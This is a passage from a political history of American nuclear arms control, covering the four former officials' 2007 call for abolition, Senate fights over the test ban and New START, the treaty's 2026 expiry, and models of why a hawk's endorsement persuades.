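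- stop producing material for weapons and phase out highly enriched uranium in civilian use
- work harder to settle the regional conflicts that give rise to new nuclear powers

Someone who thought zero was impossible could still favor most of this list. The test ban, which the Senate had rejected once, was the hardest item politically. The four set no date for reaching zero and wrote little about how to enforce it. They argued that other countries would not see the steps as fair or urgent without "the bold vision," and that nobody would find the vision realistic without the steps.

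Their framing was mostly about security. They dwelt on terrorists, accidents and new nuclear states, and mentioned "America's moral heritage" only near the end.

### Old arguments from new people

David Krieger, who led the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a group that sought to abolish nuclear weapons, responded within two days. In *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, Krieger (2007) was amazed less by the article's proposal than by who had written it. To people like him, he wrote, "there is nothing new in their arguments." He had heard them from campaigners since the end of the Cold War, and also from Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, and General George Lee Butler, a former head of the US Strategic Command. The novelty was that former officials from both parties were making the case together.

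The Global Security Institute, another abolitionist organization, was just as pleased with the statement. In its *GSI eNewsletter* (2007), Ambassador Robert Grey welcomed support from people "so clearly identified with a realistic approach" to security. Two members of the institute's Bipartisan Security Group, Thomas Graham and James Goodby, had helped to develop the statement by taking an active part in the Hoover conference.

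Conservative readers also noticed the names first. The Washington Examiner's *Advice for the Nuclear Abolitionists* called the joint bylines the most remarkable thing about the articles. *Ghost Dance at the Apocalypse*, an editorial in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, counted the four among deterrence's "truly surprising critics."

A famous hawk's support had not been enough before, however. Paul Nitze, who had done much to stop SALT II, called for nuclear disarmament in his last op-ed in 1999, at 92. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disarmament Redux* (2008), similar earlier appeals had largely been ignored. Nitze was at least as hawkish as any of the 2007 authors, and his appeal was more out of character. But the four had the advantages over him of writing as a group, representing both parties, and publishing three months after North Korea tested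 a bomb. They also had an organization to keep drawing attention to the subject after the first week.

### Endorsements and money

*Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, by Shultz, Kissinger and colleagues, named fourteen former secretaries of state, defense secretaries and national security advisers in January 2008 who had indicated "general support." They included Colin Powell, James Baker, Madeleine Albright and Zbigniew Brzezinski, as well as Melvin Laird, who had insisted on new weapons in exchange for backing SALT I. Shultz later estimated that about three-quarters of the living holders of those three offices had endorsed the goals, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011).

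By giving only general support, these people committed to less than they would have by signing the text. The participants in a second Hoover conference, in October 2007, did endorse the text. They included General John Abizaid, who had recently retired from commanding American forces in the Middle East. Shultz read the conference a letter from Nancy Reagan, who wrote that a world free of nuclear arms had always been "Ronnie's dream," according to the Hoover Institution.

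According to Drell's *Working toward a world without nuclear weapons* in Physics Today, Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, supported the four officials' approach in a speech in June 2007, and Norway offered to host a conference in Oslo in February 2008. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists the British and Indian prime ministers, Gordon Brown and Manmohan Singh, among later supporters of the goal.

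Former leaders in thirteen countries published similar articles, according to Shultz, Perry and colleagues' *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*, a booklet that reprints the first four *Journal* articles. Its list includes groups from Britain, France and Russia, but none from China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. A separate campaign, Global Zero, began in Paris in December 2008 with a hundred signatories and a target date of 2030, according to Brookings' *Is a World Without Nuclear Weapons Really Possible*.

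Nunn's Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran the campaign's daily work through a Nuclear Security Project, in cooperation with Hoover. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, had started NTI with Nunn in 2001. Turner wanted to pursue abolition immediately, while Nunn preferred practical steps. Turner pledged $250 million in AOL stock, but the stock collapsed, and NTI nearly had to wind down before other donors stepped in. Carnegie gave almost $4 million between 2004 and 2011 and coordinated its grants with the MacArthur Foundation. Warren Buffett pledged $50 million for a related NTI project, an international bank of reactor fuel that would give countries less reason to enrich their own uranium.

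NTI also made a documentary about the four, *Nuclear Tipping Point*, with an introduction by Powell. Obama screened it at the White House in 2010, and NTI showed it to members of Congress and their staff the next year.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave the most precisely documented support. It began funding nuclear security work in 2008, partly because it saw the 2007 article as a sign that policy might soon change. It made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation the foundation commissioned. Some of the money helped advocates build relationships with retired senior officers and religious leaders.

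The people the evaluators interviewed credited this campaign with helping to win approval of New START. But 26 of the 35 were grantees, other funders, advisers or foundation staff, who had reasons to think well of it. The foundation also wanted the Senate to approve the test ban treaty, and kept that goal even after some interviewees thought it no longer had a chance.

### Obama takes up the goal

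Barack Obama embraced the goal of a world without nuclear weapons while seeking the Democratic nomination in 2008. The Nation's *The Old and New Shapes of Nuclear Danger* described the goal as a dividing line between him and Hillary Clinton. John McCain, the Republican nominee, quoted Reagan's hope of seeing nuclear weapons "banished from the face of the Earth" and said it was his dream too. After the election, Obama made clear that he supported the four former officials' initiative, according to *A Joint Enterprise* (Andreasen, 2009).

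On April 5, 2009, in Prague, Obama committed the United States to seeking "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons." *Remarks of President Barack Obama (Excerpts)* (2009) includes two qualifications: the goal might not be reached in his lifetime, and the United States would keep an effective arsenal as long as nuclear weapons existed. His advisers also defended the goal as a way to press North Korea and Iran. Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for policy on weapons of mass destruction, told The Washington Times (2009) that seizing "the moral high ground" served national security.

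Six weeks later, Obama invited the four to the Oval Office. In his *Remarks Following a Meeting on the United States Nonproliferation Policy* (2009), he credited them with having "helped inspire" the Prague policy. He also explained that their company was useful to him because nobody would accuse such "hard-headed, tough defenders of American interests" of being dreamers. Shultz answered that all four supported both the goal and a strong deterrent "all the way along to zero." He preferred to call the subject nonpartisan rather than bipartisan.

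Some peace campaigners disliked the arrangement. A writer for Common Dreams (2009) complained that three of the four had prepared and threatened "apocalyptic wars," and thought Obama had brought them in for "political reinforcement."

The four probably gave Obama political cover more than they changed his mind. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, he had written his senior thesis at Columbia on Soviet nuclear disarmament, and he called Nunn to discuss nuclear weapons soon after entering the Senate, two years before the first article. Nunn himself thought the group's greatest contribution might have been "freeing up the political space" for Obama.

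### The case against zero

Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, and John Deutch, who directed the CIA under Clinton, replied to the four in the *Wall Street Journal* on November 19, 2007. As with SALT II, experienced officials disagreed with each other.

Brown and Deutch argued that countries seek nuclear weapons to improve their own security, so an American promise to disarm in the distant future would not directly change their minds and might weaken the deterrence that American weapons still provided. But they still wanted to cut the arsenal to the lowest number of weapons that deterrence required, which they thought was probably well below the 8,000 or more that the United States then had.

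A response on the Federation of American Scientists' page *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* argued that defenders of the arsenal are inconsistent. They often claim that American nuclear protection keeps Japan and South Korea from building their own bombs, so it is odd to say that American weapons affect no one else's decisions. The objection is fair, but it also supports keeping the arsenal, because it implies that Japan might build a bomb if the United States gave up its own. The response's stronger argument was that terrorists would most likely get a bomb by stealing it, or the material for it, from a government, so the size and security of national stockpiles matter even if terrorists cannot be deterred.

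Other critics relied on history. The Air Force Association's editorial pointed out that Washington and Moscow had been extremely cautious through 45 years of rivalry. Jack David of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization, recalled that the Soviets had rejected an American abolition plan as early as 1946. In *The Dangerous Fantasy of a Nuclear-Free World*, he regretted that "otherwise responsible people" such as Kissinger and Perry had turned an old hope into a policy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Abolition* (2008) proposed that the United States oppose the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping its own.

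Much of this disagreement was about how governments behave. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), supporters of disarmament assume that leaders who understand the common danger will cooperate on an unprecedented scale. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy made eliminating nuclear weapons conditional on resolving the regional disputes that lead rivals to arm. *The Dangerous Illusion of 'Nuclear Zero'*, published in The Wall Street Journal, called such assumptions "other-worldly."

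The four had partly conceded the point in January 2008. They compared zero nuclear weapons to the top of a mountain that nobody could yet see, and argued that standing still was also dangerous. In *Roots and risks of total nuclear disarmament*, Drell acknowledged that countries would still know how to build bombs after abolishing them, and that inspections to catch cheating would have to be far more intrusive than any so far. He was optimistic that inspectors could detect a country rebuilding its weapons. It was less clear what other countries would do next, and the four had said only that countries should reach a consensus on how to respond.

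Events have fit Brown and Deutch's prediction better. North Korea tested its second bomb seven weeks after the Prague speech. But the four former officials had mainly hoped that a commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons would make other governments more willing to help, and the United States never moved far enough toward that goal to test the idea fairly.

### The turn to protecting the deterrent

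The third article, "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent," appeared on January 20, 2010. The four still supported abolishing nuclear weapons, but most of the article was a request for money. They praised the three national weapons laboratories and called for urgent investment to repair the damage from five years of deep budget cuts. They cited a commission led by Perry and another former defense secretary, James Schlesinger, which had recommended modernizing the weapons complex.

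Schlesinger was a notable ally because, as Robbins recalls in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, he had accused Reagan of "casual utopianism" after Reykjavik. He and Perry disagreed about abolition but could agree on the laboratories' budget.

The four argued for the spending on the grounds that the country would need more confidence in each weapon if it had fewer, and that verifying a world without any would take the same scientific skills. They also wrote that national defense "will always take precedence over all other priorities." In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had demanded strong laboratories in return for supporting the test ban. This time the advocates of disarmament asked for the spending themselves, while American and Russian negotiators were still working on New START.

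In March 2011, the four wrote about deterrence again. They listed events that nuclear weapons had failed to prevent, including the Soviet interventions in Hungary and Czechoslovakia and the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and urged countries to rely mainly on other means of deterrence. But they wrote that America must keep a reliable stockpile as long as nuclear weapons existed, and that American and Russian cuts would reach a limit if other countries built up their forces. They accepted that some governments would keep their weapons until the conflicts around them were settled.

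The fifth article, published on March 6, 2013, had a narrower agenda. The Japan Times' *To cut nuclear attack risks, take warheads off high alert* (2013) lists its subjects as nuclear security, the next steps after New START, verification, and taking warheads off high alert. Foreign Policy Blogs' *The Four Statesmen Return to the Rostrum* (2013) suggests that the four were answering two Republican senators, Bob Corker and James Inhofe, who had published an article in the *Journal* the week before.

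### Effects on opinion, votes and arsenals

The clearest change was that respectable people in Washington could now talk about disarmament. The subject had long been taboo in the foreign policy establishment, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says the idea "lay fallow" between Reykjavik and the first two *Journal* articles. Much of the praise for the campaign comes from organizations that paid for it. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Five Cold Warriors and Their Quest to Ban the Bomb* (2015) discloses that Carnegie funded both NTI and Taubman's book. But the opponents' responses are good evidence of the change, because they show that Brown, Deutch and others thought the proposal serious enough to need an answer.

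The articles also made it easier for a president to state zero nuclear weapons as a goal. Any effect on Republican votes is harder to find. The retired officials who signed or endorsed the articles had no votes to cast, and they risked little by praising a distant goal. The test ban treaty never returned to the Senate floor. McCain, who said in 2008 that he shared Reagan's dream of a world without nuclear weapons, voted against New START two years later, after a debate in which opponents used the goal of zero against Obama.

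The arsenals also did not change as the four had hoped. In 2013 they noted that the world had less than a third as many nuclear weapons as in 1986, but most of that reduction came before their first article. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Hoffman pointed out in 2012 that the United States held about 2,800 more in reserve, which the treaty did not limit. Perry himself had defended that reserve in 1994 as a precaution in case reform in Russia failed.

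## Republican votes fall away: from the 1999 test ban defeat to the end of New START

### The test ban, 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that Kennedy had left out of the 1963 treaty. President Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up until Clinton submitted two other agreements, on missile defense and climate change.

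In July 1999, all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Trent Lott, the majority leader, surprised them that autumn by offering a vote within days. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the final terms allowed 18 hours of debate and one amendment from each party's leaders. By comparison, the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

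Democrats accepted, partly because they expected to wait until at least 2001 if they refused. They did not know that Jon Kyl of Arizona and James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary, had been quietly lobbying undecided Republicans. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Kyl later said that 34 senators, enough to block the treaty, had been won over by September 14.

Clinton had the military endorsements that earlier presidents had worked hard to get. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified for the test ban treaty, as did his predecessor, John Shalikashvili, and Defense Secretary William Cohen, a former Republican senator. Two other former chairmen, David Jones and William Crowe, came to the White House on October 6. In *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, Clinton (1999) thanked them and several Nobel laureates. Clinton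 had also promised six safeguards. Most resembled those of 1963, but a new one provided for withdrawal from the treaty if officials could no longer certify that an essential weapon was safe and reliable.

The test ban's opponents also included prominent defense figures. Six former defense secretaries, including Schlesinger, Cheney and Melvin Laird, who had served under Nixon, wrote to the Senate that a permanent ban on all tests was incompatible with American security. Helms could also cite two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, John Vessey and Thomas Moorer. Laird and Moorer had both backed SALT I.

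Some of Clinton's witnesses hedged. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that the program to maintain warheads without testing them was heading into "uncharted waters." The next day they wrote that they were confident in it if Congress fully funded it. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, said in a *Senate Floor Speech* that she had asked Shalikashvili whether the country should test at some point to check the scientists' assumptions. He had replied, "I don't know. I won't pretend to understand the physics of this enough." A general could reassure senators about the military value of a small, undetected Russian test, but he had to rely on the laboratory directors, as the senators did, to judge whether warheads would still work in thirty years.

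### Lugar votes no

On October 7, Richard Lugar announced that he would oppose the test ban treaty. Its chances were already slim, but International Information Programs, a US government news service, reported that his opposition reduced them further because colleagues respected him on arms control. In *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (1999), he listed five treaties he had fought for, including INF, START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and said this one was not "of the same caliber." Given that record, undecided Republicans could not dismiss his opposition as habit, as they could Helms's.

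He had three main objections:

- The laboratories' program for maintaining warheads was unproven and might not be fully working until 2010.
- The treaty's inspections were weak. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection went ahead unless members voted to stop it.
- The penalties for cheating were unlikely to deter a government that badly wanted a bomb.

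The Arms Control Association answered the first objection with figures from a 1996 study by the laboratories. They had found some 830 defects in stockpiled weapons since 1958, less than 1% of them through nuclear tests and the rest through routine disassembly and inspection. This weakens the claim that the country needed nuclear tests to discover aging parts, though it does not settle whether scientists could be sure of a repair without one. On inspections, Cohen and the generals argued that tests too small to detect would not matter militarily.

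Lugar also complained that the debate was rushed and "highly politicized," and that many senators knew little about the treaty. Sixty-two senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone the vote. Lott wanted Clinton to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, and Clinton refused. When Democrats tried to put the treaty aside by a procedural vote, every Republican, including those who had asked for a delay, voted with Lott, and the Democrats lost 55 to 45.

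The Senate then rejected the treaty, 48 to 51, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds majority. John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter were the only Republicans in favor, and Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present."

Lott said politics had played no part. Joseph Biden told the Senate just before the vote that it was really about "ending the regime of arms control," according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Both exaggerated, since Lugar's objections were specific to this treaty, but the procedural vote showed that two dozen Republicans would rather follow their leader than get the delay they had asked for.

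The defeat is weaker evidence against hawkish messengers than it first appears. By Kyl's count, opponents already had enough votes to defeat the treaty three weeks before Clinton's witnesses testified. Clinton had won the support of four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs by early 1998 but did little to bring their case to senators. Lugar, John Warner and Pete Domenici all voted no. Michael Lubell, who ran public affairs for the American Physical Society, complained that for more than two years the White House had avoided courting these three, the Republicans most likely to bring others along.

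Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, compared the vote with the Senate's approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier. The same Democratic president sought approval for both treaties from a Republican Senate, and both had strong public support. Bower concluded that a treaty needs sustained leadership from the president and a champion in the Senate to win over undecided members. In 1997, the administration had also negotiated nearly two dozen conditions with skeptical senators. In 1999, Lott's terms left almost no room for this, so endorsers had nothing to trade for their support.

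### Bush's treaty without inspectors

The next arms treaty to reach the Senate was much easier to approve. President George W. Bush and President Vladimir Putin signed SORT in May 2002, after about five months of negotiation. Each country would have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty did not require either country to destroy any warheads. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which would expire three years before SORT's deadline.

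No senator voted against the Moscow Treaty in March 2003, although John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered." His attempt to strengthen its verification lost by 50 to 45. Biden and Lugar both supported the treaty as it stood, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed it. Kreps and colleagues recount that when senators worried about verification, the administration pointed to START I's inspections and to warmer relations with Moscow. It defended the freedom to put warheads back on missiles as an advantage.

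Republicans who had called the test ban unverifiable thus accepted SORT, a treaty with less verification. One reason is that it risked little, since it let the United States keep the warheads it took off its missiles. Another is that Republicans trusted Bush, who had just invaded Afghanistan and was about to invade Iraq. Democrats voted yes because they preferred a weak treaty to none.

### Obama bargains with Kyl

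President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Its inspections replaced those of START I, which had ended the previous December. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), inspectors could now count the warheads on a missile directly for the first time.

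Obama's officials expected the Senate to approve New START easily because it resembled SORT. By some counts, it required smaller cuts than SORT, since it counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many the bomber could carry. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, testified that without the treaty the Russians would face no limits and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing."

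Republicans objected that New START ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States, and that it might restrict missile defense. Some also doubted Obama as a negotiator. Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that anyone with "a fundamental philosophy that we should go to zero nuclear weapons" would not negotiate effectively in a tense situation. Kyl likewise thought the Russians "get everything out of it" because Obama had been so eager for an agreement.

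A negotiator who badly wants an agreement is less willing to walk away, and the other side can exploit that. But Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and he got favorable terms in the INF Treaty. Sessions's argument works only if the president is also unwilling to build weapons or let the talks fail, which Republicans believed about Obama but not about Reagan. Obama's support for abolition gave his opponents a reason to distrust even a modest treaty.

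Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and his officials concentrated on Kyl. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee said other Republicans deferred to Kyl because arms control was a passion of his, "so when he talks, we listen." Between August 2009 and November 2010, the administration had at least thirty exchanges with Kyl, according to Kreps and colleagues.

Kyl wanted a long-term plan and budget for modernizing the nuclear arsenal. When Obama submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants that maintain warheads. Obama agreed that the facilities needed work but said he would have chosen to spend less. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion. He also assured the Senate in a letter that the treaty would not limit American missile defenses.

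Kyl withdrew from the bargain that month anyway. Obama could not easily take back the money, because he still needed other Republicans who wanted it. This is a weakness of trading a weapons program for an endorsement. A hawk who negotiates for the program gets it if the treaty passes, even if he doesn't vote for it, so he can avoid the political damage of voting yes.

Obama kept the offer in place and turned to Bob Corker, Alexander's fellow Tennessee Republican, who was also more conservative than the senator whose vote would decide the matter. On December 2, Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, James Baker, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell published an op-ed in the *Washington Post*, "Why New START Deserves GOP Support." Together, these five Republican former secretaries of state had served the last five Republican presidents. James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also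 publicly supported the treaty.

On December 22, after eight days of debate, the Senate approved New START, 71 to 26. Kyl voted no, but Corker and Alexander voted yes. Both represented Tennessee, home to the Y-12 plant, which makes uranium parts for warheads, so they also had a local reason to value the spending.

### What the endorsements bought

Two-thirds of Republicans voted against New START despite the op-ed, the generals and the $85 billion. It drew more votes against it than any earlier ratified arms treaty with Moscow. The endorsements failed if their purpose was to bring back the near-unanimous votes of 1972 or 1988.

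But with three senators absent, Obama needed only seven Republican votes, and he got thirteen. Kreps and colleagues think that the spending and the public support of prominent Republicans together decided the vote. That is plausible, but their evidence is mainly the order of events, which cannot show how many votes either would have won alone. Alexander's vote suggests that the long bargaining with Kyl helped. He had said he listened to Kyl, and he voted for the treaty on terms that Kyl had done much to obtain.

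Seven Republicans who had opposed the test ban in 1999 voted for New START: Robert Bennett, Thad Cochran, Susan Collins, Judd Gregg, Richard Lugar, Olympia Snowe and George Voinovich. Kissinger, who had come out against the test ban on the day of the vote, also supported New START. More persuasive messengers might explain these changes, but so might differences between the treaties. New START would last ten years, while the test ban was permanent. New START also limited Russian weapons that could reach the United States and restored inspections that had already lapsed. Senators had eight months to study it, compared with twelve days for the test ban.

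The hawks' gains are easier to see. According to Liang and Kimball, the promised budget averaged $8.5 billion a year, and the government now spends about $20 billion a year on the same work. The increase is smaller after inflation, but as with Carter's military budget after SALT II, the spending has lasted longer than the treaty it was meant to win votes for.

### Lugar loses his seat

In May 2012, after 36 years in the Senate, Lugar lost Indiana's Republican primary to state treasurer Richard Mourdock by about 20 percentage points.

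Arms control was one of the charges against Lugar, but probably not the main one. In a statement after the result, he listed recent votes that he had known would be unpopular with some Republicans, including his votes on New START, the bank bailout, aid to car manufacturers, and the confirmations of Obama's two Supreme Court nominees. Mourdock's supporters also attacked Lugar's friendly relationship with Obama and his lack of a home in Indiana. He was 80. He could easily have lost on the other issues alone, and probably few Indiana voters chose a candidate because of a limit on warheads.

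His defeat could still have discouraged other Republicans. Few voters would reward a senator for supporting an arms treaty, but a primary opponent could cite the vote as evidence that the senator was too close to a Democratic president. There is a hint of this in the New START vote. Four Republicans who voted on it were leaving the Senate within two weeks, and three of them (Bennett, Gregg and Voinovich) voted yes. Only ten of the 35 who were staying voted yes. Four senators are too few to prove anything, and those three were already relatively moderate, but the pattern is what we would expect if fear of primary voters held some Republicans back.

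### Presidents leave the treaties

Presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate. Bush left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, a month after signing SORT.

President Trump withdrew from two more treaties. He left the INF Treaty in August 2019. The Obama administration had accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and Trump also complained that the treaty did not bind China. In November 2020, he left the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. His administration said that Russia had restricted some flights. The hawks who vouched for the INF Treaty in 1988 had helped it win a very large majority, but this did not stop a later president from withdrawing.

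New START lasted longer. Both countries met its limits by the deadline in February 2018. Trump refused to extend it while he tried, unsuccessfully, to bring China into the talks. Two days before it was due to expire in 2021, President Biden and Putin used a clause that allowed one five-year extension without another Senate vote.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges. Putin wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and wanted Britain and France included in arms control talks. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. In January 2025, the State Department judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024.

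In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea," but in January he told the *New York Times*, "if it expires, it expires," according to NTI. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a formal American answer to Putin's offer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty."

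Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, gave the administration's reasons the next day. He called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage." According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, he also said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several.

Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor to New START and not to deploy more warheads. Two House Republicans, Brian Mast and Keith Self, had written to the State Department in January that they were ready to help the administration modernize arms control. Republicans had not given up on a treaty, but they let their own president decide what kind.

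### No limits at the end of 2026

A few days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. That promise is not binding, and neither side can inspect the other. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

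On November 19, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks," but gave no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

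China's position may have changed in one respect. It has usually insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, but Xi did not repeat this demand, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that a country needed only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were "a hard thing for me to do." If he signed a treaty, he would have the same advantage with Republican senators that Nixon and Reagan had.

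### Why Republican support fell

Party sorting is the process by which positions on an issue come to line up with party membership. The test ban vote fits this pattern well, since 50 of 54 Republicans opposed the treaty and all but one Democrat supported it. What happened to the four Republican supporters also fits, as none of them was still a Republican senator by the time of New START. Chafee died the month of the vote, Jeffords left the party in 2001, Smith lost his seat to a Democrat in 2008, and Specter left the party in 2009.

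A speaker on a panel published by Arms Control Today after the 1999 vote thought that Helms, Kyl and their allies would object to any agreement, but the vote on SORT proved otherwise. Partisan sorting seems to have affected which presidents Republicans trusted more than what they thought of treaties. SORT, which Bush negotiated, also demanded less than New START, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of the president's party. But Republican support fell from 100% for SORT to 33% for New START, and the modest differences between the treaties don't easily explain a drop that large.

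Russia's conduct explains the end of the treaties better than it explains the Senate votes. Russia tested a banned missile, invaded Ukraine and stopped inspections, which would have made a treaty harder for any president to defend. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations (*Nukes Without Limits*) that today's security environment and that of 2010 were like "night and day," partly because of China's growing arsenal. Russia's invasion of Georgia before the New START vote gave some senators new doubts, but every Democrat who voted still supported the treaty. The test ban was a worldwide agreement, so distrust of Moscow can explain only part of its defeat.

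The third explanation is that the Senate lost specialists such as Sam Nunn and, later, Lugar. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation acknowledged in 2013 that senators knew less about nuclear policy than they once had. With fewer informed colleagues to consult, a senator would have more reason to follow the party.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Lugar, Warner and Domenici were all in the Senate in 1999, and all voted against the test ban. Kyl knew the subject as well as almost anyone and used his knowledge to defeat treaties. Republicans who had served with the older specialists also voted much like newer senators on New START. Seven of the 19 who had been in the Senate for the test ban vote supported New START (37%), compared with six of the 20 who arrived later (30%), a difference that means little in groups this small.

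The loss of specialists may matter more for the next treaty than it did for New START. By 2021, only two of the thirteen Republicans who had voted for New START were still in the Senate, Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska.

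## Why a hawk's endorsement persuades: the formal argument, 1985 to 2025

Presidents Nixon, Carter and Obama all promised weapons or larger defense budgets to hawks whose support they wanted for a treaty. Other senators usually knew about these bargains. It is not obvious why those senators should have trusted an endorsement given in exchange for such promises, or why a hawk's endorsement should be more persuasive than a neutral expert's. Political scientists and economists have studied these questions since 1985, mostly with simple mathematical models.

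### Advice from a biased source

The political scientist Randall Calvert started with the more general problem of how a rational person should use imperfect advice. In a 1985 article, "The Value of Biased Information," he showed that under some reasonable conditions people should prefer advisers who share their leanings. The result holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and people don't enjoy hearing their own views repeated.

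Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a senator thinks half of all proposed treaties are safe and will vote for one only if she is at least 90% sure it is safe. A neutral expert endorses 80% of safe treaties and 20% of unsafe ones. His endorsement makes her 80% sure, which is not enough, so his advice can never change her vote. A hawk endorses 30% of safe treaties and 1% of unsafe ones. The hawk's endorsement makes her 97% sure, so she votes for the treaty.

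The hawk's refusals are much less useful. A refusal lowers her estimate of the chance that the treaty is safe only from 50% to 41%. If she relies on the hawk, she also loses the 70% of safe treaties that he turns down.

In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's potential harm better than a neutral adviser's warning would. Myers thought this mattered most to leaders who would be held accountable for a mistake.

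But more bias is not always better. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, considered a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal one, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader eventually replaces the informed adviser.

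### Why it took a Nixon

Nixon had built his career on anticommunism before he visited China in 1972, and "only Nixon could go to China" became a common saying. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) turned the saying into a theory. A government knows more than voters about whether a policy will work, but voters can't just take its word, because it may want the policy for ideological reasons. Under some conditions, a governing party is more likely to be reelected when its proposals are less typical of it.

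An earlier version, Cukierman and Tommasi (1995), used Israel as an example. For ten years Menachem Begin had opposed trading land for peace, but as prime minister he gave up the whole Sinai peninsula in return for peace with Egypt. In their simplest model, a leader learns from intelligence reports whether giving up land would greatly improve the chances of peace, holding more land would be the better policy, or neither is true. The leader then makes a proposal, which voters accept or reject.

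Suppose each of the two unusual situations has a 20% chance, leaving 60% for ordinary times. A dove likes giving up land, so he proposes it both when the evidence calls for it and in ordinary times. Voters who hear his proposal therefore see only a one in four chance that the country needs it, and they vote no. Cukierman and Tommasi compare the dove's position to crying wolf, since voters reject his proposal even when he is right. A hawk proposes giving up land only when the evidence is strong enough to overcome his own preference, so voters believe him.

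The same hawk has no special credibility when he asks for more land, because he would ask for it in ordinary times too. In this theory, a reputation for toughness adds credibility only to policies that a tough person would normally oppose.

The theory also has limits that the saying leaves out. In a second model, about elections, moderate policies are still more likely to come from the expected party, and only large changes are more likely to come from the other side. Such reversals should also be rare, because the circumstances that justify them are rare. This conclusion appears in the 1995 version and again in the summary of a later draft (Cukierman and Tommasi 1997).

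In *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, Cowen and Sutter (1998) separated issues that depend on information from issues that depend on values. Knowing the facts could in principle bring people to agree on a policy if they disagree about information, but not if their values differ. In their model, politicians know which kind of issue they face and voters do not. A right-wing president can then signal that a left-wing policy is desirable. On this account, a hawk could reassure a senator who wondered whether inspectors would catch Soviet cheating, but could do little to persuade one who objected in principle to dealing with Moscow.

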